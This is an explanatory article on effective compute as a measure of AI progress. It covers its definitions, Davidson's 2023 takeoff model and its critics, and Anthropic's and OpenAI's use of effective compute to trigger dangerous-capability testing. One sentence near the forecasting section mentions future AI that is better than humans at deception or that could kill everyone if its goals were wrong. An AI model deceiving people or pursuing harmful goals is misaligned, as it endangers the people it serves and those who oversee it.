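# Effective compute as a measure of AI takeoff

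## What effective compute is and how it is calculated

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative, meaning able to do more or less all the mental work people do. Forecasters' estimates of how long takeoff will last range from under a year to several decades.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Many people who model takeoff plot it against time because they need a quantity that rises fairly steadily and goes along with what AI systems can do. Test scores are harder to use. Hernandez and Brown point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that machines took 15 years to reach human level on a test of reading handwritten digits, but nine months on a later test of language understanding. Equal gains in score can also represent unequal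 progress, since going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%.

OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a post that accompanied Hernandez and Brown's paper, likens the correction to adjusting dollars for inflation. (It runs the other way, of course. A dollar buys less than it used to, and a unit of computation accomplishes more.)

### Recipes and scaling curves

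Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, as it processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training data. Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 6×10²⁴ FLOP.

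The recipe is everything else about the training run: the network's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts its parameters, the data, and the procedure. People usually call progress in recipes "algorithmic progress". One writer in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks this name is probably a bit of a misnomer, since much of the improvement may come from better data.

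A recipe's scaling curve shows how model quality changes with compute when the recipe stays fixed. A better recipe needs less compute for the same performance, so its curve lies further toward the low-compute side. Effective compute is based on the horizontal gap between the old curve and the new one, which is the saving in compute at the same performance. That saving is always a ratio of FLOP to FLOP, whereas the vertical gap, the extra performance from the same compute, is in whatever units the test uses.

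### Two definitions

The simple definition is a product:

E = A × C

Here C is the training compute of a run, A is the algorithmic efficiency of its recipe, and E is the effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the training compute that a fixed older recipe, called the reference recipe, needs to reach a given performance, divided by the training compute that the run's recipe needs to reach the same performance.

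Suppose a lab trains a model with a new recipe on 3×10²⁵ FLOP, and the methods of 2020 would have needed 3×10²⁶ FLOP to produce an equally good model. Then A = 10, and the run's effective compute is 3×10²⁶ FLOP, although the hardware performed only a tenth of that many operations. The unit is "FLOP at 2020 methods", much like an economist's "2020 dollars", so the figure is meaningless unless the reference recipe is stated.

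The exact definition works directly with the curves. Let f₀(C) be the performance that the reference recipe reaches with compute C, and f₁(C) the performance that the new recipe reaches. Then:

E = f₀⁻¹(f₁(C))

To calculate E, one trains a model with the new recipe on C, measures its performance, and uses the reference curve to find how much compute the old recipe needs to match it. In the example, f₀ reaches the same score at 3×10²⁶ FLOP as f₁ does at 3×10²⁵. If the old recipe's curve levels off below that score, no amount of compute would be enough, and E is undefined.

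The two definitions agree for a constant A only if the curves are parallel on a logarithmic compute axis, where multiplying compute by ten is always a shift of the same length. For example, if the new recipe needs a tenth of the compute at every scale, its curve is the old curve shifted one order of magnitude to the left. Then f₁(C) = f₀(10C), and the exact formula gives E = 10C for every C. If the curves are not parallel, the horizontal gap between them varies, so the ratio A = E/C applies only to runs of the size at which it was calculated.

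A bit of algebra shows how much this can matter. Say performance is the model's error in predicting text, and the part of the error that training can remove falls as k₀C^(−a₀) for the reference recipe and as k₁C^(−a₁) for the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives:

E = (k₀/k₁)^(1/a₀) × C^(a₁/a₀)

If the two exponents are equal, C appears to the first power and A is a constant. If the new exponent is 25% larger than the old one, A grows as the fourth root of C, so a recipe that multiplies effective compute by 10 at 10²¹ FLOP multiplies it by 100 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A forecast that applies the smaller factor to the larger run will underestimate its effective compute by a factor of 10.

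*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares real curves of this kind in experiments. It defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) does as well as the old method with compute C. The gain is indexed by the old method's compute rather than the new one's, but the ratio is the same. When f is constant, it equals the single multiplier A.

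### The gain from one innovation

Algorithmic efficiency describes a whole recipe. The same comparison also works for one change to a recipe, and there it has its own name, the compute-equivalent gain, which comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model on compute C without the innovation and measure its performance.
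2. Measure the performance with the innovation, at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would have reached this better performance without the innovation.
4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

If the innovation helps as much as five times more training would have, the gain is 5.

Step 3 is the hard one, because usually nobody has trained the bigger model. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had to settle for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20.

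The measured gain in effective compute depends heavily on the test, and the formula does not determine which test gives the real figure. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained further on human examples and preferences. They found that the extra training gave a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions, more than 130-fold on some other language tests, and none on many more.

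Effective compute can be calculated only after someone chooses a performance measure, which is why *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, calls it a relative metric. The choice also means that a supposed input includes a measurement of output. Whether this makes the concept circular is an open question in the safety policies of AI companies.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation by Ege Erdil and colleagues, lists further distinctions that a single number leaves out. Some calculations can run in parallel on many chips and others must run one after another, but a FLOP count doesn't distinguish between them. Researchers may also get better at reducing the compute needed for existing AI capabilities faster than they get better at developing new ones. The A in the formula covers both kinds of progress, though the second presumably matters far more for takeoff.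 *GATE* still uses effective compute as a good enough abstraction and notes that major AI labs use it in their planning.

### How growth rates combine

Effective compute is appealing partly because its growth is easy to calculate. E is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their yearly growth factors multiply. If each grows threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. In logarithms the rates add, so two threefold rises of about 0.48 orders of magnitude each make 0.95. At that pace a ten-thousandfold increase takes a little over four years, compared with more than eight from growth in training compute alone.

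The example is close to what happened. Using Epoch AI's figures, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on an early forecast, reports that training compute grew 3.6 times a year and efficiency 3.0 times, so effective compute grew about 10.7 times a year.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) further splits training compute into the money spent on the largest training run and the FLOP that each dollar buys. The growth rate of effective compute is then the sum of the growth rates of spending, FLOP per dollar and software efficiency.

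*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) splits the efficiency term into one part for parameters and one for data. It starts from a scaling law in which a model's error depends on its parameters N and its data D, and treats better methods as if they increased both every year, giving "effective parameters" and "effective data". Since compute is roughly 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. If better methods double each of these every two years, effective compute doubles every year with no change in hardware or budget.

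### Origins in 2020

Hernandez and Brown, then both at OpenAI, popularized the idea. They measured how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier whose success in 2012 set off wide interest in neural networks. AlexNet's accuracy was 79.1% on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled pictures, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. They retrained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the FLOP each one used to reach that accuracy. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a version of ShuffleNet 25 times less, and EfficientNet, from 2019, 44 times less. The required compute therefore halved about every 16 months over seven years. Over the same period, hardware improving at the original Moore's law rate would have cut the cost of compute by a factor of 11.

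They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute used in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold growth in efficiency at the AlexNet level by 2018, and estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold. They acknowledged that this was speculative. Their definition of the product is close to the exact definition above. It is how much one would have had to scale up the models of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that", to reach the abilities of 2018. They had first considered defining it by what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a huge budget, but rejected that because nobody could observe it.

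The figures of 25 and 44 are uncertain. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its creators had stopped there, the 44 would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown thought a bigger error made the figures too low, because their method measures progress only after a capability exists and so leaves out the ideas that made AlexNet possible. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, adds that an accuracy target as low as AlexNet's tends to understate progress compared with a higher one.

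Hernandez and Brown measured efficiency in training, not in running a finished model. They said they cared more about which systems people could build than about how efficiently those systems ran. In their data, the two kinds of efficiency had improved at similar rates. ShuffleNet, for example, also needed 18 times less computation than AlexNet to classify a picture equally well. But a large gain in one kind can come with a large loss in the other. In one technique from Davidson and colleagues' survey, a second model grades 100 candidate answers to a math problem and submits the best. They estimate that this improves results on a math test as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would. Setting it up takes only about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then takes about 200 times as much compute to produce. From here on, algorithmic efficiency means efficiency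 in training.

The other source from 2020 is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when AI might have an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system using the architectures and algorithms of 2020. She considered several comparisons with biology, such as the computation in a human brain or in the whole of animal evolution, and weighted them by plausibility. In the family of estimates she trusted most, the middle values ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. One of the larger training runs of the time, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 10²³ FLOP. All her estimates are in FLOP at 2020 methods, so those methods are the reference recipe.

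Cotra then let the requirement fall over time as methods improved, and compared it with the compute someone could afford. She based the rate of improvement mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, but assumed slower progress because image classification seemed unusually easy to optimize. This rate turned out to be the weakest part of the forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she and Davidson assumed efficiency gains of around 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is 200%.

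Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's, keeps the requirement fixed and lets the supply of effective compute grow instead. The two approaches are algebraically equivalent, because a system that takes R FLOP to train with 2020 methods becomes possible when C reaches R/A, which is the same as A × C reaching R. But with R fixed, only A × C changes, so one can ask how quickly it grows from the level needed for a useful AI to the level needed for a transformative one.

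## Davidson's 2023 model of the step from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. He wrote his report at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to estimate how many years that would take. Nearly every step of the estimate uses effective compute, so it illustrates the measure's uses and limits well. Epoch AI reports in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* that it coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website where anyone can enter different assumptions.

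### What the percentages mean

A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. Office work counts, and so do parts of a plumber's job, such as looking at the problem and choosing how to fix it. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson weights each task by the total people earned doing it in 2020. If people earned 1% of all wages while writing emails, that task makes up 1% of the total.

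AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and organizations could adapt their workflows within a year if they prioritized doing so. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing it. Davidson uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks, whether as one system or many.

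World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so AI that could automate 20% of their tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could get AI to 5%, and at 50% it might already be transforming the economy. The model times the step from 20% to 100% by what AI could do, so delays in putting it to work don't count.

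### Distance divided by speed

Davidson measures the distance from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks by the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of those tasks. His best guess is four orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of 10,000, and he considers anything from one to eight OOMs plausible. In his central scenario, training AI that can perform 20% of tasks takes 10³² FLOP with 2020 methods, and training AGI takes 10³⁶.

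The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run, with training compute split as before into FLOP per dollar and dollars spent:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

"Software" here means algorithmic efficiency. Davidson uses instantaneous growth rates, where a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^g each year, because these rates add exactly. In one of his examples, spending grows at 30% and the other two factors at 40% each, so effective compute grows at 110%, or about half an OOM a year. At that rate, six OOMs take a little under 13 years.

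To make his forecast, Davidson had to guess what happens after "wake-up", the point at which investors and governments grasp what AI is worth. He placed wake-up at the time when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. He guessed that world spending on AI chips would then grow at about 22% a year, based on loosely related cases such as the chipmaker TSMC's revenue, munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The share of the world's computing power used for one training run could grow much faster, but only until it reached perhaps 10%. He expected software to grow at 31% a year, and FLOP per dollar to double about every three years at first and then more quickly.

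Together these give about 0.7 OOMs a year while the share is rising and 0.4 afterward. If the rising share accounts for one OOM of a four-OOM gap, the other three take 3/0.4 = 7.5 years. Davidson rounds this to eight years, an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year. Takeoff would last roughly this long if people used the new AI systems only for demonstrations.

He then built a much more detailed simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, and got several other answers.

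| Version of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple division, no automation | 8 years |
| Full model, no automation | 12 years |
| Full model, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

The full model includes delays and bottlenecks that the simple division leaves out, which lengthen takeoff. AI's own contribution to research then shortens it by a factor of about 2.5.

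### How automation speeds up research

Better AI automates more tasks, which leads to still better AI in three ways. This automation makes the economy bigger, so there is more money for training runs. It also speeds up research on chips, so a dollar buys more FLOP, and research on algorithms, so each FLOP accomplishes more. Every factor in the identity therefore grows faster as AI crosses the gap.

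To put a number on this, Davidson borrowed a standard tool from economics, the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Output depends on the amount of work y done on each of many tasks:

Y = (∫ yᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If ρ is negative, neglected tasks limit how much work on the other tasks can achieve.

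If AI takes over a share x of the tasks, the human workers move to the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1−x) times as much labor. If AI supplies the same amount of labor to each of its tasks, output rises by that factor. If AI labor is unlimited, the automated tasks drop out of the integral, and output rises by a factor of (1−x)^(1/ρ−1). Davidson guesses that ρ is −0.5, which makes the upper limit 1/(1−x)³. Automating half of all tasks would then multiply output by 2 to 8, while automating 20% would multiply it by only 1.25 to 1.95.

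The same formula applies to research, with "research done per year" in place of output. Davidson turns research into progress with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which research effort drives progress but progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. For software, each doubling of cumulative research spending brings only about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, and he calls the spending data behind that figure shaky.

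Limited equipment slows the loop, because some tasks need machines that neither people nor AI can replace. Unlimited AGI without any new equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, though it would speed up chip research about a hundredfold; Davidson calls these figures wild guesses. In software research, the scarce equipment is computers for running experiments.

Davidson also thinks AI research is easier to automate than most work, because there is plenty of code to learn from and little need to handle physical things. In a post on the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI able to automate 20% of the economy's tasks would speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 if it could do only 20% of AI research tasks, and 1.8 if it could do 40%.

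The median doubling times in Davidson's simulations show the loop taking hold:

| Doubling time, in years | 10 years before full automation | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years. World output surely grows too fast in the table, as Davidson acknowledges, because businesses in the model adopt AI without delay. The table counts back from the end, which partly addresses the complaint that 20% is an arbitrary starting point.

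Each of the 10,000 simulations drew its inputs at random from ranges that Davidson considered plausible. He threw out draws that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research, and this lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs lasted less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5, counting only simulations that reach full automation by 2100. The median date for full automation was 2043. (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives slightly different medians of 3.6 years and 2045.)

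The most influential input was the compute needed for AGI, followed by the gap. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median takeoff shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7. If AGI is easier to train, there is less room for a wide gap below it. Training runs would also still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff began, so a company could scale up quickly by buying more.

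### Evidence for the size of the gap

Nobody has trained a system at either end of the gap, so all the evidence for its size is indirect. Davidson weighted each kind of evidence from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | What Davidson took from it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | An upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | A tighter upper limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5 OOMs | 4 |
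| Progress within one kind of task | About 5 OOMs | 3 |
| Brain size in animals | About 3 OOMs | 2 |
| Brain size in humans | 2 to 3 OOMs | 3 |
| Need to train on long tasks | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |

Davidson's upper limits on the gap come from subtraction. The largest known training run in mid-2022 used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, so if AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap can't be wider than 12 OOMs. Davidson also thought that 20% of tasks would need at least 10²⁷ FLOP, judging by what AI could do at the time, which lowers the limit to nine OOMs.

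For differences between kinds of task, he used researcher Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how future GPT models would do on a set of language tests. In that extrapolation, models reached 90% on the easiest test about four OOMs of training compute before they did on the hardest. Davidson subtracted one OOM because newer training methods get more out of each increase in compute. He then added two because people had picked these tests to be about the right difficulty for language models, and real work varies far more.

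The oddest argument for the size of the gap draws on human brains. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 4.5 more IQ points. Making something ten times larger takes about 24 steps of 10%, so a tenfold larger AI model might gain about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. Training compute grows roughly as the square of model size if the data grows in proportion, so the gap is two OOMs. Davidson recognizes that human IQ is a poor measure of machine ability, since a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and a person with an IQ of 45 can't.

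The need to train on long tasks, by contrast, raises the compute required. If AI can learn the easier work from examples that take ten seconds, but the hardest work needs examples that take a month, each example of the hardest work requires about five OOMs more compute.

Practical difficulties could narrow the gap again. An AI that turns a plan into a presentation isn't much help if someone must first rewrite every plan in a special format. If most jobs are hard to automate until AI can do nearly all of their parts, many may become automatable at about the same time.

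In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, which Open Philanthropy published, an invited reviewer rated the problems with this evidence as severe. The reviewer thought progress within one domain was the wrong thing to look at, because AI has gone through the whole human range in some domains before entering it in others. Comparisons of brains put all intelligence on a single scale, so at best they give lower bounds, which shouldn't be averaged. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two OOMs and another shows that it is at least five, then the gap is at least five, not the average of three and a half.

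The reviewer seems right about the averaging, which would put the best guess above four. But the difficulty of automating part of a job is a reason to lower the estimate, and nobody knows by how much.

### Why measure an input

Because this gap is so uncertain, one alternative is to measure takeoff by something observable, most obviously GDP. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, had defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

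Davidson also reports GDP forecasts but trusts them less. Economic signs may appear only long after AI has become dangerous. GDP can also diverge from AI's capabilities, because a house needs bricks however many AI workers are available to design it. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two. Forecasting GDP also requires all the assumptions of a capability forecast, plus more about equipment, regulation and integrating AI into businesses.

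The share of tasks is closer to what Davidson wants to know, but he concedes there is no straightforward way to measure it. The economy also keeps adding new tasks, and whether AI "can do" a task depends partly on the price. He says his capability measures risk being made-up concepts from a growth model.

Effective compute makes up for some of this because, as Davidson mentions, the growth rates of its components add. He could estimate chip production from factories, hardware progress from research budgets and software progress from past algorithms, then sum the results. There is no similar way to build up the growth of a task share.

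Another advantage of effective compute is that it has no upper limit, whereas the share of tasks AI can perform stops at 100%. Davidson can therefore use it to model progress past AGI. (He guesses that AI far better than humans at nearly everything would follow in less than a year.) The measure also covers systems that nobody has built, as long as someone guesses how much effective compute they would take to train.

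Effective compute also fits into economic models. In the Full Takeoff Model, goods and services, hardware research and software research each have a CES production function that takes effective compute as an input alongside labor and capital. The amount used in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do, and the amount available for running AI determines how many AI workers there are. The model uses one software number for both, as if efficiency in training and in running AI always changed together.

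Davidson's model still relies on an output measure. It defines the start and end of takeoff as shares of cognitive tasks, and someone has to decide how much effective compute each share corresponds to.

### What has to be true

Davidson's scale assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough for AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had been given two to five years to experiment with it. Nobody can observe this, which is why Hernandez and Brown rejected a similar definition. If the methods of 2020 would have leveled off short of AGI, the gap is undefined. Cotra's framework allowed for this by assigning some probability to no amount of compute being enough.

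Davidson also assumes that better algorithms only reduce the compute required. One of the reviewer's two objections concerned chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reviewer saw this as a change in kind that a study like Hernandez and Brown's can't capture, and wouldn't have been shocked if another such trick had led to AGI within a few years.

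The other was that a better recipe's scaling curve might not run parallel to the old one. In experiments by Droppo and Elibol (2021), the removable error of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, fell with an exponent of 0.197, compared with 0.167 for the older LSTM networks. The ratio is 1.18, so between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP the advantage of transformers grows by a factor of 10^(12×0.18), or about 150. Three more changes of this sort before AGI would make a forecast with constant multipliers too low by a factor of several million, though this extrapolates a long way from two measured exponents.

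Using more compute to run a finished model can also reduce the compute needed to train it. Davidson thought that letting AI think for longer could shrink the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and found that this brought AGI about five years closer. This option was switched off in the version of the model that the reviewer saw.

Davidson's model doesn't include data, a limitation he says could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how long it takes to produce suitable data and training environments. He suggests that a fuller model might have a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with more compute or more data. Some of his reasoning about compute would also apply to data, but the supply of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

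### Sudden jumps and the shape of the curve

The remaining assumption is that capability rises continuously with effective compute. This doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because a continuous curve can be very steep. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson pairs a gap of one OOM with growth of two OOMs a year, which gives a takeoff of six months. His conservative pairing, eight OOMs at 0.5 a year, gives 16 years. Effective compute could grow by two OOMs in a year if, for example, a single company bought most of a leading chipmaker's output for that year and did a training run 100 times larger than any before.

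Within the model, then, a sudden jump is a narrow gap. The trouble is that the gap controls more than the distance from 20% to 100%. The model needs a compute requirement for every share of tasks, and its code calculates them all from the AGI requirement and the gap. It takes the seventh root of the gap, u, and divides the AGI requirement by u⁴ to get the requirement for 50% of tasks, by u⁷ for 20%, by u^8.5 for 10%, by u^9.5 for 5%, and by u^10.5 for the point where automation begins. This is what comes out for three sets of beliefs, in FLOP at 2020 methods:

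| Share of tasks | Best guess (gap of 4 OOMs) | Harder last tasks (gap of 7 OOMs) | Sudden jump (no gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^30.0 | 10^28.5 | 10^32 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^32 |
| 20% | 10^32.0 | 10^32.0 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35.0 | 10^32 |
| 100% | 10^36.0 | 10^39.0 | 10^32 |

If someone decides that the last tasks are 1,000 times harder than Davidson thought but doesn't change their estimate for the first 20%, the model's formula alone makes the first 5% more than ten times easier. Wake-up then comes about two and a half years sooner.

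The sudden jump goes wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose someone thinks that AI able to do 20% of tasks will be one clever trick away from doing them all. With no gap, u is 1 and every share of tasks has the same requirement, so even the easiest tasks require 10³² FLOP. Wake-up then comes three years later than in the best-guess scenario, even though the person changed only their view of the final step.

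A critic who found this in the code and objected to it on the EA Forum rewrote the code so that the early requirements depend only on the 20% level. A sudden jump then no longer changes the date of wake-up, and it brings AGI forward by 3.4 years, compared with a little over one year in the original. Commenting on the critique, Davidson defended the original arrangement on the grounds that if tasks lie close together above 20%, they probably do below it as well. That is a reasonable default, but in his best-guess scenario the code makes the gap from about 1% to 20% at most half as big as the gap from 20% to 100%, whereas he expected it to be at least roughly as big.

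The critic also questions one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner because useful AI comes earlier and helps with the research. In the model, making takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years. But this follows only if whatever slows takeoff has no other effect. Stubborn bottlenecks could both widen the effective compute gap and make AI less helpful in research. When the critic widened the gap to seven OOMs, lowered ρ to −1.25 and removed the option of thinking longer, takeoff was slower and AGI came later. The conclusion therefore holds for changes to one input of the model at a time, and applying it to the world needs a separate argument. The objection doesn't affect the division of distance by speed, which doesn't depend on how the early tasks are arranged.

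Davidson made some allowance for jumps that a narrow gap can't represent. He gave about a 6% chance to a discontinuity around the human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress, and added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. He also lengthened the other takeoffs by about 30% to account for frictions that the model ignores. His final median was still three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance of more than 20.

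### The forecasts since 2023

The dates are now mostly of historical interest. Davidson's central scenario had wake-up around 2034, and within months some readers thought this was too late. The assumption of slow software progress, which he took from Cotra, has held up worst. He knew of faster estimates at the time and called his choice conservative.

If software improves threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, its instantaneous growth rate is 110%, compared with the 31% Davidson used. At the higher rate, the slower phase of the simple calculation runs at about 0.75 OOMs a year instead of 0.4, and the last three OOMs take four years instead of seven and a half, even if AI does none of the research.

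Not everyone thought his dates were too late. Kannegieter posted a review, with Davidson's encouragement, that gives five arguments for later ones.

Later models kept effective compute but changed other parts of Davidson's model. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of *GATE*, Greenblatt thinks that *GATE* models investment better. In *GATE*, AI earns revenue by automating work and investors put it into more chip factories, whereas Davidson assumed growth rates for investment before and after wake-up. Epoch AI recommends *GATE* for broad patterns but considers its exact predictions much less reliable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaced the share of tasks that AI can do with the length of task that it can complete, which people can at least test.

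Davidson's model can give a date for AI that adds $10 trillion a year to world output, or for AI whose combined mental work exceeds that of 10 billion people, but not for AI that understands its own situation, is better than any human at persuasion or deception, or would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. He thinks these milestones probably correlate with things the model does predict, but dating them would first require an estimate of how much effective compute each one takes.

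## Effective compute in the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

Davidson used effective compute to forecast AI capabilities. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI used it to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Both have since stopped using it this way. Their attempts to define the measure also illustrate the main logical objection to it, which is that effective compute is really a performance score.

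### The rules of 2023

Thorough tests for dangerous abilities take a lot of work, so a company can't repeat them after every small change to a model. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It thought more dangerous future models might need testing after every twofold increase.

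Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model "if no improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques are included". The company would measure it by tracking how capabilities scaled, using metrics such as cross-entropy loss, a model's error in predicting text that it didn't see in training.

Anthropic also wanted a sixfold safety margin between the level at which its tests gave a warning and the level that worried it. Suppose a model would set off the warning at 10²⁵ FLOP and become dangerous at 6×10²⁵. If the company tests it just short of 10²⁵ and finds nothing, the next test comes just short of 4×10²⁵. The dangerous level is then still a factor of 1.5 away, so training can continue while staff run the tests.

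OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 18, 2023) set a shorter interval between tests. OpenAI planned to test often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework didn't define effective compute. Effective compute already counts better algorithms, so the separate mention of breakthroughs is odd. Perhaps OpenAI wanted to cover breakthroughs that its measure might miss.

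Epoch AI's figures imply that effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles in three and a half months and quadruples in seven.

### What replaced them

After a year, Anthropic loosened its rules in version 2.0 of the policy (October 15, 2024), which dropped the fixed sixfold margin and extended the three-month testing interval to six months. On a web page that lists the policy's changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round of tests under the earlier rules three days late. It also admits that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques couldn't predict such a margin with confidence.

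Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 from May 14, kept effective compute and defined it more fully. A model needed full testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one, and a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains was enough to qualify. A K-fold increase meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks by an amount "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but it called the method an open research question and warned that it might switch to another metric. It measured post-training improvements in calendar months because it had no metric for their effect.

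The same version included a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. AI would cross it if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 from training compute, 2.8 from algorithmic efficiency and 3 from post-training. Growth over two such years would be 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate of post-training gains, for which Anthropic had no metric. Without it, the threshold would be about 140-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

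Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July 8, the term "effective compute" appears only in the list of past changes. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed, but sets no numerical threshold for this.

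AI now crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's aggregate capabilities progress at double the usual rate, plausibly because of automated research. Effective compute no longer defines the threshold, but a footnote uses it to illustrate the doubling. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and double the rate would be about 81-fold.

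Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, no longer includes the twofold rule. Testing now covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agent that represents a "substantial increase in the capability frontier" (even if only staff use it), and updates with unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning now let it release better models more often, with less training than before. The framework's highest threshold for AI self-improvement is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. AI would have to keep up this pace for several months.

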